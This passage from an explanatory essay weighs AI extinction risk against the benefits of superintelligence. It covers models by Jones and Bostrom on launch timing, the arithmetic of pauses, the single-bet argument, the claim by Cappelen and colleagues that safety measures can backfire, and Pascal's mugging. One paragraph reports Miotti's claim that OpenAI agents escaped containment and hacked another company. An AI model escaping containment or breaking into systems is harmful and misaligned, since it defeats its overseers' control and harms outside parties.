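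If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. That is below today's value of 6, so society should not start, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

His second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in return for various benefits.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
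|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Disputes about whether to proceed with AI can depend on how much people value longer life compared with extra consumption, as well as on how dangerous they think AI is. With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk, because people who already live comfortably have little more to gain from money. Longer life does not lose value in the same way, and Jones describes it as being in the same units as extinction risk. At the experts' median risk estimate of 3%, 10% growth would justify going ahead if γ is 2 but not if it is 3. Halving the death rate would justify it in both cases.

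Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they should accept lower risks than those in the table.

### Deaths that AI might prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) centres his argument on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery that a patient with heart disease is considering, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

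Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a chance x of immediate universal death raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it applies to a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose. The October statement asks for a delay, which Bostrom analyzes with a second model. In that model, safety research reduces the risk each year while people keep dying of other causes. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. If the risk from AI is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises a person's chance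 of surviving both dangers from 50% to 53.6% (0.975 × 0.55). Waiting keeps improving her chance until the risk is about 19%, which takes about nine years. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's delay lowers her chance from 95% to 93.1%, so an immediate launch is better.

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the early harm of waiting, because 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 6%, although the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom also finds that the best launch date moves later if people care less about distant years. Under many assumptions, he favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

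Bostrom's more important restriction is that he counts only people who already exist. Many of them would die during a 20-year delay, but extinction would also prevent every later generation. Someone who gives those generations much weight would accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. In an introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that the paper omits factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper expects people to quote it as one, whatever Bostrom intended.

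The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient who accepts a 50% chance of dying in surgery risks only her own life, and a healthy 20-year-old can refuse the same operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for both of them.

### What a pause has to achieve

Bostrom assumes that safety improves during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines what happens if it doesn't. A laboratory that pauses stops running the risks of building more powerful systems, but the systems that already exist remain dangerous. If they carry a risk w per month and research reduces it at a rate m, a pause of d months adds

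w(1 − e^(−md))/m

to the total hazard. If research achieves nothing, this is simply wd, and the pause does harm.

Suppose w is 0.1% a month, the later steps carry a hazard of 5%, and knowledge gained during the pause reduces both at the same rate. If research reduces the danger by about 10% a month, a year's pause adds 0.7 percentage points of risk and later removes 3.5. If research reduces it by only 1% a month, the pause adds 1.1 points and removes less than 0.6. Miotti's claim that slowing down achieves nothing is therefore right only if safety research achieves almost nothing in the extra time. The calculation also supports OpenAI's plan to tie limits to progress in monitoring more than it supports a fixed-length pause. A permanent ban does not depend on research in this way, because the later steps never happen, but existing systems would still need safeguards.

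### Staking everything on one bet

Some people think superintelligence needs different rules from other technologies because nobody could try again after a failure. In a note accompanying the October statement, Prince Harry wrote that there is "no second chance". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the Sanders bill that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. By contrast, aviation became safe because no single crash killed everyone and investigators could study each one.

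The Kelly criterion, which forbids a gambler to stake everything if there is any chance of total loss, seems to support this view, but it applies to money that a gambler can divide and bet repeatedly. Humanity can't stake only part of itself on superintelligence. Jones also uses a logarithm when γ is 1, yet he accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction because he gives death a score of zero, which is only finitely worse than life today. In Kelly's formula, total loss is infinitely bad. The mathematics of gambling therefore can't settle whether to take the bet until someone decides how bad extinction is.

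The single-bet argument is stronger if there will be many bets. Companies will probably build a series of increasingly powerful systems, and surviving one launch does not protect people from the next. If each of 20 systems has an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A government should therefore judge the systems' combined risk.

The argument is also weaker when developers build a series of systems, because small failures may come before a large one. According to Miotti, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company. People can learn from such an incident, as they do from a plane crash, if less capable systems fail in the same ways as more capable ones.

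### Whether safety measures can make things worse

If small failures are useful warnings, preventing them might be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, develop this worry with the example of a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. A friend who gives it to her helps her to climb higher, so that she dies when she falls instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, a safety measure might keep an AI system working until it is powerful enough to do far more damage. Their argument has four premises:

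- an AI system will fail at some point, in a way that kills at least 10,000 people
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be
- safety measures make the first failure happen at a higher level of power
- people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The premise that matters most is that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI would fail and kill 10,000 people, and that the measure delays any failure until it would kill a million. If failure is still certain, the measure is a disaster. If the measure leaves only a 0.5% chance that AI ever fails, expected deaths fall to 5,000. In general, a measure that makes the eventual failure k times worse must bring the chance of failure below 1/k to be worthwhile.

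Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast. Every safeguard relies at some point on fallible people, and preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm does not. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came. These are reasons to expect failure eventually, but they don't make it certain, and the result of the calculation depends heavily on whether it is.

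Minimising the damage of the first failure can also increase the total damage. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, although the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They accept this but think AI is less predictable, since a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. A government acting on this possibility would have to let thousands of people die in the hope that others would then prevent a larger disaster.

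The argument applies only to safeguards that let developers build more powerful AI. A halt prevents AI from becoming more powerful, so it does not satisfy the premise that safety measures raise the level of power at which AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their view. Anyone who accepts all four premises has a better reason to support a halt than to abandon safety work and keep building.

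### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes dismiss the case for a halt as Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous stake makes up for a negligible probability. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The figures support him. Bostrom's mugger relied on a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, while the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260.

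Narayanan and Kapoor object instead to the size of the stake. They argue that if extinction counts as the loss of every person who might ever live, reducing its probability becomes everyone's top priority no matter how small the risk is. This is a fair criticism of arguments that depend on those future lives, but it does not apply to Jones's $100,000, which counts only people alive today at the value regulators already use for road safety.

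A single treaty might reduce the chance of extinction by only one in a million, but, like asteroid defence, it could still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. A reduction of that size would save 8,000 lives on average, worth $80 billion at $10 million per life.

Price shows that the stated probabilities are not tiny, but they may be guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and the true probability could be much lower. If it were one in a million, eliminating the risk would be worth $10 per person instead of $100,000. At $10 each, the total for the United States would be about $3.4 billion, which would pay for a lot of testing and research but would not justify halting an industry.
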